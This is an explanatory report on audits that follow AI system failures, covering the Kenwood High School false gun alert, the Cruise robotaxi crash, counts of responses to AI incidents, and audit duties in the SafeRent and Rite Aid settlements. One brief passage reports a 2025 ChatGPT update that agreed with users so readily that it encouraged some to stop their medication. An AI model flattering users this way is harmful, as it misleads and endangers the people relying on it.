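# Algorithmic audits after AI system failures: when they are used and what they deliver

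## What an audit after a failure is, and the forms it takes

An algorithmic audit is a systematic check of an automated system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated standard. The auditor reports the result to someone other than the people who built the system. Some audits happen on a schedule or before a product goes on sale. A post-failure audit begins because an artificial intelligence (AI) system has failed, or is credibly alleged to have failed. For example, a driverless car may have injured a pedestrian, or a hiring tool may have rejected one group of applicants far more often than another. Companies, regulators and campaigners all call for such audits, which differ widely in what the auditor examines and who pays for the work.

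A false alarm at a Maryland school gives an idea of what people want to learn from an audit after a failure. On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while they waited for a ride home from football practice. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia security company, was scanning the school's cameras for guns and flagged one of the teenagers, 16-year-old Taki Allen. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the account of what happened next in the lawsuit that the students filed a year later. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." School safety staff had already looked at the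 images and cancelled the alert.

People ask much the same questions after any event like this. The first is what happened, and in this case why armed officers answered an alert that staff had cancelled. The second is who was harmed, and whether the software flags Black students more often than others. All four boys are Black, and Allen's grandfather told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that he believed racial bias had played a part. The third is whether the problem has been fixed. That question became pressing within three weeks, when another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. Officers moved students out of the way while they searched, and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

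### Failure, audit and remedy

A failure is an event or pattern in which an AI system in use harms people or breaks a rule. The fault may lie in the model or in how people used it, and at first nobody may know which, so the definition starts from the harm and leaves the cause open. At Kenwood, for example, four teenagers ended up in handcuffs even though Omnilert's system may well have operated as designed. As Matthews (2026) notes in *What is Omnilalert?*, the company has maintained that it did, because the software detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review.

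A system can also fail by doing nothing. A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running and missed the gunman's pistol. No court has ruled on the claim. Other failures are patterns that no single victim can see. An applicant rejected by an unfair hiring model learns only of their own rejection, and the unfairness becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

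An audit produces information, whereas a remedy repairs a harm, compensates for it or prevents its repetition. Retraining the staff who handle alerts and paying compensation to the students are both remedies. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) stresses that the information from an audit guarantees nothing until regulators, courts or citizens' groups work out what it means and apply it.

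Scholars disagree about what counts as an audit, chiefly over who may carry one out. *Auditing AI*, a 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that attach to an AI system. This definition doesn't limit who the auditor is, so a company's own staff would qualify if their work were rigorous enough. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition. Diakopoulos explains that independence is central to it, out of concern that a conflict of interest may compromise the audit's results. Read strictly, their definition would exclude a company's in-house reviews and cast doubt on reviews by firms that the company pays.

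Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, narrows the term in another way. In an interview with Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, Metaxa describes an audit as a way to probe a system and measure its outputs without direct access to its internals. This definition suits academics and journalists, who often have only black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and observe outputs, but it fits accident reviews poorly because reviewers spend much of their time on logs, emails and interviews.

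The wide definition is more useful for studying failures, provided that every audit is labeled with who did it. The companies involved in an accident produce many of the reviews that follow, and a definition that excluded these reviews would leave out the question of how far to trust them. The wide definition also needs a condition missing from the book's wording, that the auditor must report to someone outside the team that built the system, because otherwise any careful search for bugs would count as an audit.

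### The parts of an audit

Every audit has five parts: the thing examined, the standard it is judged against, the auditor, the recipient of the report, and the consequence. Two audits of the same failure can reach opposite verdicts because they differ in one of these parts, even if neither auditor makes a mistake.

An audit may examine the technical model, the product that contains it, or how an organisation governs its use. At Kenwood, the model is the software that scans video for gun-like shapes. The product includes the Omnilert employees who screen its detections and the text messages and app that carry alerts to schools. Governance covers the school district's rules on who may call the police. An auditor can find no fault with the model and still find serious faults in the product and its governance.

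The standard an auditor measures against can come from a law, an ethical principle, a professional body or a company's own claims. Some standards are numerical. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, mentions the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a hiring tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is only 60% of the men's, so the tool falls below the threshold. Many harms can't be measured this way. Birhane and colleagues warn that "some societal impacts of AI are not amenable to audits." One reason, according to Diakopoulos, is that certain effects become visible only over a long period.

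The auditor belongs to one of three types:

- An internal audit is the work of staff of the organisation responsible for the system. Its worth depends on how much power and independence the auditing unit has inside the organisation. When the product team checks its own product, Diakopoulos would rather call the result an evaluation or an assurance exercise.
- A commissioned audit is the work of an outside firm that the audited organisation hires and pays. The firm may see a great deal, because its client opens the doors, and the client also decides what the firm looks into.
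- A third-party audit is the work of people who have no contract with the audited organisation, such as academics, journalists or a public body. They choose their own questions. Unless the law gives them powers, they must often make do with what they can observe from outside.

Companies do not always label audits according to these types. A company may call a review "third-party" when it is paying the firm that conducts it, so the contract is a better guide to the type of audit than the press release.

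Whether an audit's findings have any effect depends on who receives them and what consequences follow. Under a test that Kun borrows from the study of government, an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. A forum can be a regulator, a court, an electorate or a manager. An audit can supply the information but cannot by itself supply the discussion or the sanction, and Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Audit tools have a similar gap. Kun describes a study by Ojewale and colleagues (2024), who interviewed experts, reviewed 435 audit tools and sorted them into seven stages, from the discovery of possible harms through data collection and analysis to communication and advocacy. Kun compared these stages with his own model of accountability and found no stage for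 debate with the audited party or for updating the system afterwards.

### Four neighbours of the post-failure audit

Developers test a system before release, using cases they expect, to judge whether it is likely to work. These tests are the only chance to catch certain rare and dangerous faults before they harm anyone. But the tests cannot include the particular people, messages and misunderstandings involved in a later failure. For example, a test of Omnilert's detector on thousands of photographs would not include a head teacher overlooking a text message.

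An impact assessment forecasts whom a system could affect and how, including through foreseeable misuse. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 covers such assessments. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a commentary for corporate audit teams, argues that an armed response to a false alert is foreseeable and belongs in an impact assessment. After a failure, an auditor can use an old impact assessment to check whether the organisation had foreseen the danger.

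Police and courts decide whether someone committed a crime or owes somebody money. They can compel testimony and punish. An auditor usually can do neither, but may find serious fault where no law was broken. But some public bodies that conduct audits have legal powers. Maryland's education inspector general, who examined the Kenwood alert, may subpoena witnesses and documents and look into private firms that do business with schools. According to the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the office cannot make arrests, most of its investigations are administrative, and its role is to recommend corrections.

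In routine debugging, engineers trace a fault and correct it without having to report it to anyone outside their team. The same engineers looking at the same logs would be conducting an internal audit if they compared their findings with a stated standard and reported them to a regulator, a board or the public.

### The main forms

Post-failure audits take four main forms, which differ in the question they put.

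| Form | Question | Usual evidence | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause review | Why did this particular event happen? | Logs, video, messages, interviews | How often the same thing happens elsewhere |
| Test for unequal treatment | Does the system decide or err differently for different groups? | Many comparable cases, real or simulated | Why any one event happened |
| Compliance verification | Is the organisation meeting the targets in a settlement or order? | The same figures, taken at intervals | Harms that the targets leave out |
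| Audit of procedures | Who may do what, with what training and what checks? | Rules, training records, interviews | Faults inside the model |

Researchers were testing for unequal treatment before AI. When they suspected landlords of discrimination, they sent them pairs of testers who differed only in one trait, such as ethnicity, and recorded how the landlords treated each tester. A landlord might treat one pair differently for other reasons, but a consistent gap across many pairs is hard to explain without discrimination. Kun recounts that Sandvig and colleagues applied this method to algorithms in 2014, replacing the testers with real or simulated users, and added direct review of the code as another method.

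Compliance verification comes after a settlement or an order has fixed what the organisation must achieve, as with the repeated checks on how Meta delivers housing advertisements. Cause reviews and audits of procedures come earlier, and in practice they overlap. A reviewer who asks why an event happened soon finds that someone did or did not do something, and then has to ask what the rules required that person to do. Two cases show how much the findings depend on where the reviewer stops.

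### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise was the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM) and ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle struck her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One of the department's stated reasons was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash, and Cruise repeated this reason in its own announcement.

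The engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical root cause of the car's behavior, while the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the media. The law firm's review was a commissioned audit because Cruise had retained the firm, although Cruise called it a third-party review.

Exponent reconstructed the crash second by second. According to Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication for insurers, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. A car that detects a person beneath it should make an emergency stop and stay put. Fortune (2024) reports that this car had wrongly labelled the event a side collision, so it began to pull over. Investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening.

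Quinn Emanuel drew on some 205,000 documents and 88 interviews with current and former employees and contractors, according to Luu's published notes summarising the firm's 195-page report. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that the lawyers blamed poor leadership and described executives who took an adversarial approach to regulators. According to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024), they did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive. They concluded that Cruise had tried to show regulators all of a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but that the regulators saw only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues", as quoted by Electrek.

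The lawyers interviewed nobody from the regulators' side, so their account of what officials learned at those meetings rests on the memory and files of the company under suspicion. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. He added that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's own and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. These limits don't make the findings false, and several of the findings embarrassed the client. But the finding of "no intentional deception" is weaker evidence than the admissions of fault, because a paid reviewer has less to gain from the admissions.

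The firm's mandate also excluded the safety of the vehicles, which the lawyers considered a matter for engineers. Their findings explain why the permits were lost but not why the car moved, while Exponent's explain the car's movement but not the loss of the permits.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. By late January 2024 five state and federal bodies were investigating, including the Department of Justice. The published audits can't account for all of this, because Cruise lost its permits in October and made the layoffs in mid-December, before the two reports appeared on 25 January. The clearest official use of the reports was still to come. A Californian administrative law judge had directed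 Cruise to attach the law firm's report to its motion for approval of a settlement it had offered in a case before the state's Public Utilities Commission. The report would therefore go both to the client and to a public body that could accept or refuse the company's terms.

### The gun alert in Baltimore County, October 2025

Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published the first account, a timeline, eight days after the police stopped the four students. Omnilert's alert arrived at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, two school safety managers and a police department liaison reviewed the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with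 a weapon". The timeline was a modest internal audit that established the sequence of events but did not explain how it had been possible.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education then took up the case after receiving several complaints, some alleging that the system was ineffective and others that its algorithm targeted students of colour and disadvantaged students. The office is a public body with no contract with the district or Omnilert, and the governor, the attorney general and the state treasurer must agree unanimously on who leads it. It calls such work an investigation and reserves the term "investigative audit" for wider inquiries that need extensive data analysis. By the definition above, the Kenwood inquiry was a third-party audit. It combined three of the four forms because the inspector had to address the cause of the event, the allegation of unequal treatment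 and the district's procedures. He sent his findings to the superintendent in November 2025 and required a written reply by 9 January.

He concluded that the software "did not show any bias", as quoted in The Banner, because it considers only moving objects, not race or gender. He attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand and the way the object in it reflected light, not simply to the software mistaking a bag of chips for a gun.

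The reason given for the finding on bias is weak. A detector that never receives a person's race as an input may still misread images of dark-skinned people more often, for instance because the contrast between hand and object differs. To settle the question, an auditor would have to compare false alert rates between groups of students, much as paired testers compare how landlords treat different applicants. Allen's grandfather was not persuaded. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities had the boys been white, which no examination of the software could answer.

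The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. The inspector found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both rates hold for the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original detections led to a justified call. The students' lawsuit treats the second figure as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews explains that this goes too far, because some of the alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that did deserve a closer look. Even if those alerts are not counted as errors, the arrangement depends almost entirely on the people who sort the alerts and on everyone else following their decisions.

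At Kenwood, three people authorized to decide looked at the pictures and made the right decision within two minutes. The inspector traced the failure to what happened afterward. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Under the district's rules, principals received such messages for awareness only, and only the trained reviewers were supposed to validate an alert and notify the police. But nothing stopped a principal from setting off a police response by another route. The Kenwood principal opened the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image, which made the cancellation message easy to overlook on a phone screen. She told the inspector's staff that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to the police. The district said it had trained its principals in person before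 the system went live, but the inspector could not confirm this because the district could not produce attendance logs.

Bureau of AI describes the finding as a failure in the school's delegation of authority. The principal's message to the resource officer reportedly called the object "maybe not" a gun. The report became more certain with each handover, without any new evidence, and by the time patrol cars set off it described a suspicious person with a weapon.

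An auditor who examined only the model would have missed all of this. They would have recorded one false positive, from a system that produces a great many, and might have recommended a better detector. A better detector would reduce the opportunities for the mistake, but the next cancelled alert could still be mishandled in the same way. The commentary in Bureau of AI makes this point about findings of bias, which concern the model and have no bearing on whether the chain from alert to dispatch is safe. It recommends that auditors walk through the whole chain and include a case in which one person cancels an alert and another acts on the original.

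The inspector's recommendations likewise had little to do with the software. He advised the district to review how many people receive alerts, to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and to train executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. It said it had already retrained administrators and police that November, and that the inspector had affirmed the results of the district's own review.

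It is harder to say whether the problem is fixed. The AI Incident Database, in *Baltimore County Public Schools community*, dates the Parkville alarm to 7 November. That was two days after a staff safety meeting but before the inspector had delivered his findings, so the alarm cannot count against his recommendations. It may not be the same fault either, since reviewers who misjudge an image make a different mistake from a principal who misses a cancellation. Firmer evidence would have to come from a re-audit, which measures the same system again by the same method and could count how many cancelled alerts still reach the police.

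The students also sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, according to *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They want damages, which the inspector had no power to award, and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

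## How often failures lead to an audit, and who starts it

Maryland's inspector general examined the Kenwood alert because several people complained and his office had authority over the school district. Other failures may have no complainant, or no office with the authority to investigate. Nobody knows what share of failures lead to an audit, because no register lists all AI failures or the audits that follow them. The best available substitute is to count how people responded to each incident in a public collection.

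### What followed 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) counted the responses to incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers maintain. They read the summaries of all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 and found that 671 of the incidents had led to a tangible response, such as a refund, a product redesign or an investigation that had consequences. They drew 200 of these 671 at random and sorted the responses by hand into ten types. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the summary and linked articles for all 1,060 incidents and record which types of response had occurred and who had started them.

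| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
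| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

One incident can appear in several rows. Investigations were about three times as common as design changes, more than five times as common as compensation, and more than seven times as common as discontinuation.

Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 incidents, the media 77 and AI companies 72. These add up to more than 357 because several parties sometimes investigated the same incident. Investigators differ in what they can do with their findings. Spain's data protection authority fined a company, Plastic Forte, for using facial recognition without proper consent. The news organisation ProPublica published an exposé of a McKinsey system for analysing violence at the Rikers Island jail in New York, but the jail kept using it.

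The researchers compared the model's coding with human coding on a separate set of 200 cases. The two agreed on whether a response had occurred 87% of the time, averaged over the ten types of response. For investigations, they agreed 80% of the time on whether there had been one and 65% of the time on who had started it. Each type had only 20 test cases, so 80% agreement means four disagreements, too few to show whether the 33.7% figure is too high or too low. The order of the main responses is more reliable than the exact percentages, and the split between regulators, media and companies is less reliable still.

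### Why these figures do not count audits

Xiao and colleagues use "investigation" to mean any formal effort to examine an incident. They include the work of Ko Narin, a journalist who exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools. Ko's reporting prompted a government investigation, but it did not check a particular system against a stated standard. The study has a separate category for "auditors and oversight boards", who investigated only 0.8% of incidents, or eight or nine cases. This undercounts audits, because the study lists a regulator's audit under regulators and a company's internal audit under companies. The number of audits visible in the repository is therefore between eight and 357, and the published counts don't allow a narrower estimate.

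Press coverage also determines which failures enter the repository. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIAAIC's definition covers only an event that "becomes public". The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The monitor automatically groups news stories within a four-day window, so an event that returns to the news months later may be counted twice. Any estimate of the share of failures that lead to an audit therefore depends on which total is used as the denominator.

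Companies disclose little that would fill the gaps in news coverage. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found only 33 (1.7%) reported there.

Reviews that companies never publish are missing too. Figma, which makes design software, released an AI feature that people suspected of replicating copyrighted designs. Its chief executive launched an internal review, but the company never fully disclosed the findings. The review counts as an investigation, although outsiders cannot tell what standard it applied or whether it was thorough enough to call an audit. This case reached the news, but if Figma had found the problem first and reviewed the feature quietly, the repository would contain neither the failure nor the review. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis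 for AI Agents*, note that outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold developers to account when the records stay inside the company.

Unreported failures probably get fewer outside investigations than reported ones, so 33.7% may overstate the rate for failures in general. Secret internal reviews, however, would make the true rate higher. No one has measured either effect.

### A second count, from the AI Incident Database

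*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) used a different database and reached very different numbers. The study started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed malicious misuse, pure misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. A program then searched the reports for words suggesting that an organisation had met nine obligations drawn from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

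In 57.5% of the incidents, the program found signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, mostly after the harm and under outside pressure. Its closest test for an investigation, a search for words about responsibility and investigation, found evidence in only 8.5%. Xiao and colleagues report nearly the opposite pattern, with recalls and removals in 11.4% of incidents, discontinuations in 4.4% and investigations in 33.7%.

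Part of the difference comes from the samples. Scams and anonymous deepfakes often have no identifiable operator who could withdraw anything, and Mumtaz and colleagues had excluded most of them. The method probably matters more. A keyword search can mistake a suspended employee for a suspended product, and it misses an inquiry that a journalist describes in other words. The researchers did not check their coding against expert judgments and list this as future work. Xiao and colleagues' figures also contain errors, but their method did include a human check.

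Organisations found only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and litigants brought the other 456 to light. The true proportion found internally must be higher, because a problem that a company catches and fixes in private rarely reaches a public database.

Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's duty to monitor deployed systems, compared with 5.3% of the others. Internally detected incidents were bound to score better, because the program used the method of detection as part of its evidence of monitoring. The EU adopted the Act only in June 2024, so many of the organisations could not have been breaking it when their systems failed.

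### What makes an audit likelier

An audit seems more likely when a failure attracts publicity, falls under a regulator's jurisdiction, leads to a lawsuit or involves a public-sector operator. Substantial counts support only the regulator's role, and the evidence for the other three factors comes from individual cases.

Government bodies took part in about three in five of the investigations that Xiao and colleagues counted, and they imposed penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents that led to any. These figures show who investigates, but they don't prove that having a regulator with jurisdiction makes an investigation more likely. That would require comparing similar failures with and without such a regulator.

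*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on publicity. It studied 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm and found that owners tended to respond sooner when criticism spread widely. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when it decided to halt it, two weeks after an Associated Press story. However, the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so they had few obscure failures to compare. The incident databases don't provide that comparison either, because every entry has had some publicity. The number of articles per entry isn't a reliable measure of how much publicity a failure received, since a single volunteer often submits most of the articles.

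Publicity about an AI failure may draw little response from the organisation responsible, even when it is easy to identify. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. In 45% of them, one organisation had both built and deployed the system, which makes responsibility easy to assign, yet these made up only 33% of the incidents with a recorded response. Most of the recorded responses came from victims, legislators or other outsiders, or were remarks prompted by a journalist or regulator. Only five were official statements volunteered by a company, and none of these explained what the company had learned.

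Who is harmed may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an official probe within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call their evidence on this point tentative.

Lawsuits followed 176 of the incidents in the AIAAIC repository. The study doesn't show how many of those lawsuits led to an investigation, but individual cases suggest that lawsuits can. In Idaho, people sued the state after an algorithm cut their home care budgets. According to Johnson and colleagues, their lawyers spent over $40,000 on expert consultations and 2,000 hours of their own time before winning a settlement. Few people harmed by a faulty system could pay for that themselves.

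Public bodies are more exposed to outside scrutiny than companies because records laws apply to them. Students at Carnegie Mellon University filed a records request about Pittsburgh's predictive policing model and learned that the city had introduced it without meaningfully consulting the communities it was used to police. In Spain, an independent nonprofit interviewed women whom the government's VioGén system had assessed for their risk of further domestic violence. Richards and colleagues also found that, where one organisation had built a system and another had deployed it, the only recorded responses concerned government uses. There were very few such responses, and a small team of the database's editors had submitted many of the reports on police technology, so the pattern may partly reflect the editors' interests.

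### Raji's proposal: let incident reports choose the audits

At present, whether an audit happens depends heavily on whether the right people notice a failure. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes an alternative from Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability at the University of California, Berkeley. The United States would set up a national incident-reporting system to decide which AI systems to audit first. An independent board would certify auditors and set standards for their work, and regulators would obtain the data that certified third-party auditors need. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) run the scheme because it already had an incident database, a process for vetting outside auditors and enforcement powers.

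*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a reporting system in which members of the public would file complaints about algorithmic systems, and regulators would look for those that drew repeated complaints. Regulators could then invite auditors to inspect those systems, through contracts or bounties, and base penalties on their findings.

No agency can inspect every algorithm, so it needs a way to find the bad ones. Complaints have been a useful guide in other fields. One study of American nursing homes found that investigated complaints predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. Another found that reports to the national vaccine database, VAERS, predicted real safety problems with new vaccines. The US Food and Drug Administration also uses repeated reports about a drug or device to choose which products to examine more closely.

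Raji and colleagues also describe serious obstacles, one of which is that voluntary reports depend on who chooses to complain as well as on who is harmed. For example, residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods are less likely than others to report poor street conditions to their city, so a system based only on complaints would send inspectors elsewhere. The bias doesn't always run that way, since early complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) seem, if anything, to have come more often from minority neighborhoods. An agency would have to measure the bias in its own reports before correcting for it.

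Organisations rarely disclose the algorithms they use. The Kenwood students knew that a gun detector had set off the police response, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. People who sense that something is wrong often lack the vocabulary or evidence to say what. Complaints will therefore lead to audits of visible accidents more readily than of hidden patterns of discrimination. Covering those patterns would require other ways of choosing what to audit, and Raji and colleagues' survey of existing audit schemes includes two: US authorities inspect every nursing home regularly, and telecommunications products face random checks after they go on sale.

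Collecting reports achieves little unless someone looks for patterns in them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the complaints taken together. The agencies that run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) watch for side effects that occur more often than expected and investigate them. Existing AI incident databases resemble the CFPB's system because they mostly collect separate news events about many products and seldom hold enough reports on any one system to show how it behaves.

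Social media sometimes does the same job informally. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT agree with people so readily that it encouraged some of them to stop taking their medication. Users posted so many examples that the company withdrew the update about a week later and published an explanation of what had gone wrong. Dai and colleagues regard this as partly luck, because the fault affected all sorts of users, was easy to reproduce and was often funny, so examples spread quickly. A less entertaining fault that harmed only a small group might never have come to the company's attention.

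Several governments now require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. Raji's plan differs in that anyone could report harm, and the reports would determine where auditors go. She acknowledged in 2021 that auditors had no professional code and no agreed standard for a thorough audit, but argued that people already being harmed by AI could not wait for the field to mature.

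## Audits required by settlements, regulators and statutes

A newspaper story or a complaint may prompt one audit, but the organisation can usually refuse a second unless it has a legal duty to be audited. That duty may come from a settlement, a contract that ends a lawsuit and that a judge can enforce. It may come from a consent order, in which a regulator sets terms and the organisation accepts them, usually without admitting wrongdoing. It may also come from a statute, which binds every organisation of a certain kind, including those whose systems have never failed.

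When a case ends in a settlement or consent order, nobody has to establish what went wrong. The tenant-scoring company SafeRent Solutions, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the student lender Earnest Operations all agreed to have their systems checked without admitting the allegations. The documents regulate each company's next system in some detail but don't examine what caused the problems with the last one. They also differ widely in who does the checking.

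| Duty | Who checks | What they check | How often | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent | A fair housing organisation that both sides accept | Any new tenant score for voucher holders | Before use, with no repeat required | Not specified |
| Rite Aid, biometric systems | Rite Aid's own staff | Error rates and harm to customers | Before use, then yearly | Rite Aid's board |
| Rite Aid, data security | An outside assessor whom the regulator approves | Protection of customers' data | After 180 days, then every two years for 20 years | The regulator, which must ask for all but the first |
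| Earnest | Earnest's own staff | Lending models and automatic rejection rules | Yearly and after certain events | The state attorney general, through compliance reports |

### SafeRent: a check before the score can return

SafeRent gives landlords a three-digit score for each applicant. It also recommends whether to approve, approve with conditions or decline the applicant, based on cut-offs the landlord has chosen. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued the company in 2022 on behalf of people in Massachusetts who had applied for homes using publicly funded housing vouchers. They alleged that the score discriminated against voucher holders, and against Black and Hispanic voucher holders in particular.

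SafeRent argued that fair housing law did not apply to it because landlords made the final decision on each tenant. The plaintiffs' lawyers and the US Department of Justice replied that the algorithm still played a role in access to housing (Fortune, 2024). In July 2023 the judge allowed the discrimination claims to proceed. If she had accepted SafeRent's argument, the plaintiffs would have had to pursue landlords one at a time, and no landlord could have changed the model.

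The two sides signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) in March. The court gave final approval that November, according to Cohen Milstein, which helped represent the plaintiffs. SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million and to change its product for five years. Landlords who use its "affordable" model receive the applicant's underlying records without a score or recommendation. Landlords who use its other models receive a score only if they certify that the applicant does not currently hold a voucher. SafeRent does not have to check whether the certification is true.

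This ban has an exception for audited scores. SafeRent may put a revised score in voucher holders' reports if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, or a similar organisation agreed on by both sides has found it valid for voucher holders. Another company's score may also appear if an organisation acceptable to both sides has validated it, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may not unreasonably reject a validator that is "legitimate and reliable".

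This arrangement gives the people who sued a say in who audits the company. But the agreement leaves the standard open, because its definitions do not include "valid". A validator might test whether the score predicts unpaid rent as accurately for voucher holders as for other tenants. A score that passed that test could still cause Black voucher holders to be turned away more often than white ones, which was half of the original complaint. The agreement also does not require anyone to publish the validation or file it with the court.

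SafeRent can also avoid the audit by leaving scores out of these reports until the five years are over. That would benefit voucher holders, who would no longer face the score they objected to, but the case would then never produce an independent measurement of how the old score had affected them.

Enforcement depends mostly on people noticing a breach. SafeRent certifies to the plaintiffs' lawyers that it has made the changes, and the federal court in Massachusetts can hear disputes for five years after the certification. But SafeRent does not have to disclose any more of its records to the lawyers, so they would probably learn of a forbidden score from a landlord or an applicant who happened to see one.

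### Rite Aid: outside assessors for data security only

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against Rite Aid in December 2023 over facial recognition in its stores. The agency alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to train and oversee the employees who ran the system (FTC, 2023). It said Rite Aid's failures had injured customers, especially Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. A federal judge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its own version on 5 March (FTC, *Decision*).

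The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or on its retail websites for five years and requires it to delete the images and the models built from them. The audit requirements apply to any other automated system that analyzes customers' bodies or behavior for security, such as voice or gait recognition. They would also apply to facial recognition if Rite Aid resumed using it after the ban.

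Before using such a system, and at least once every 12 months afterwards, Rite Aid must assess it in writing. The order prescribes the contents closely:

- Staff must test the system under conditions that closely replicate those in the stores, including the way cameras or microphones capture the data and the part that employees play.
- They must measure how often it gives wrong results and look for statistically significant differences by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age and disability. Maryland's inspector general never reported a comparison of this kind when he cleared the Kenwood gun detector of bias.
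- They must record, for every match or alert, whether it was wrong and what employees did about it.
- They must review the training data, the choice of stores and the likely consequences for a customer whom the system misidentifies.

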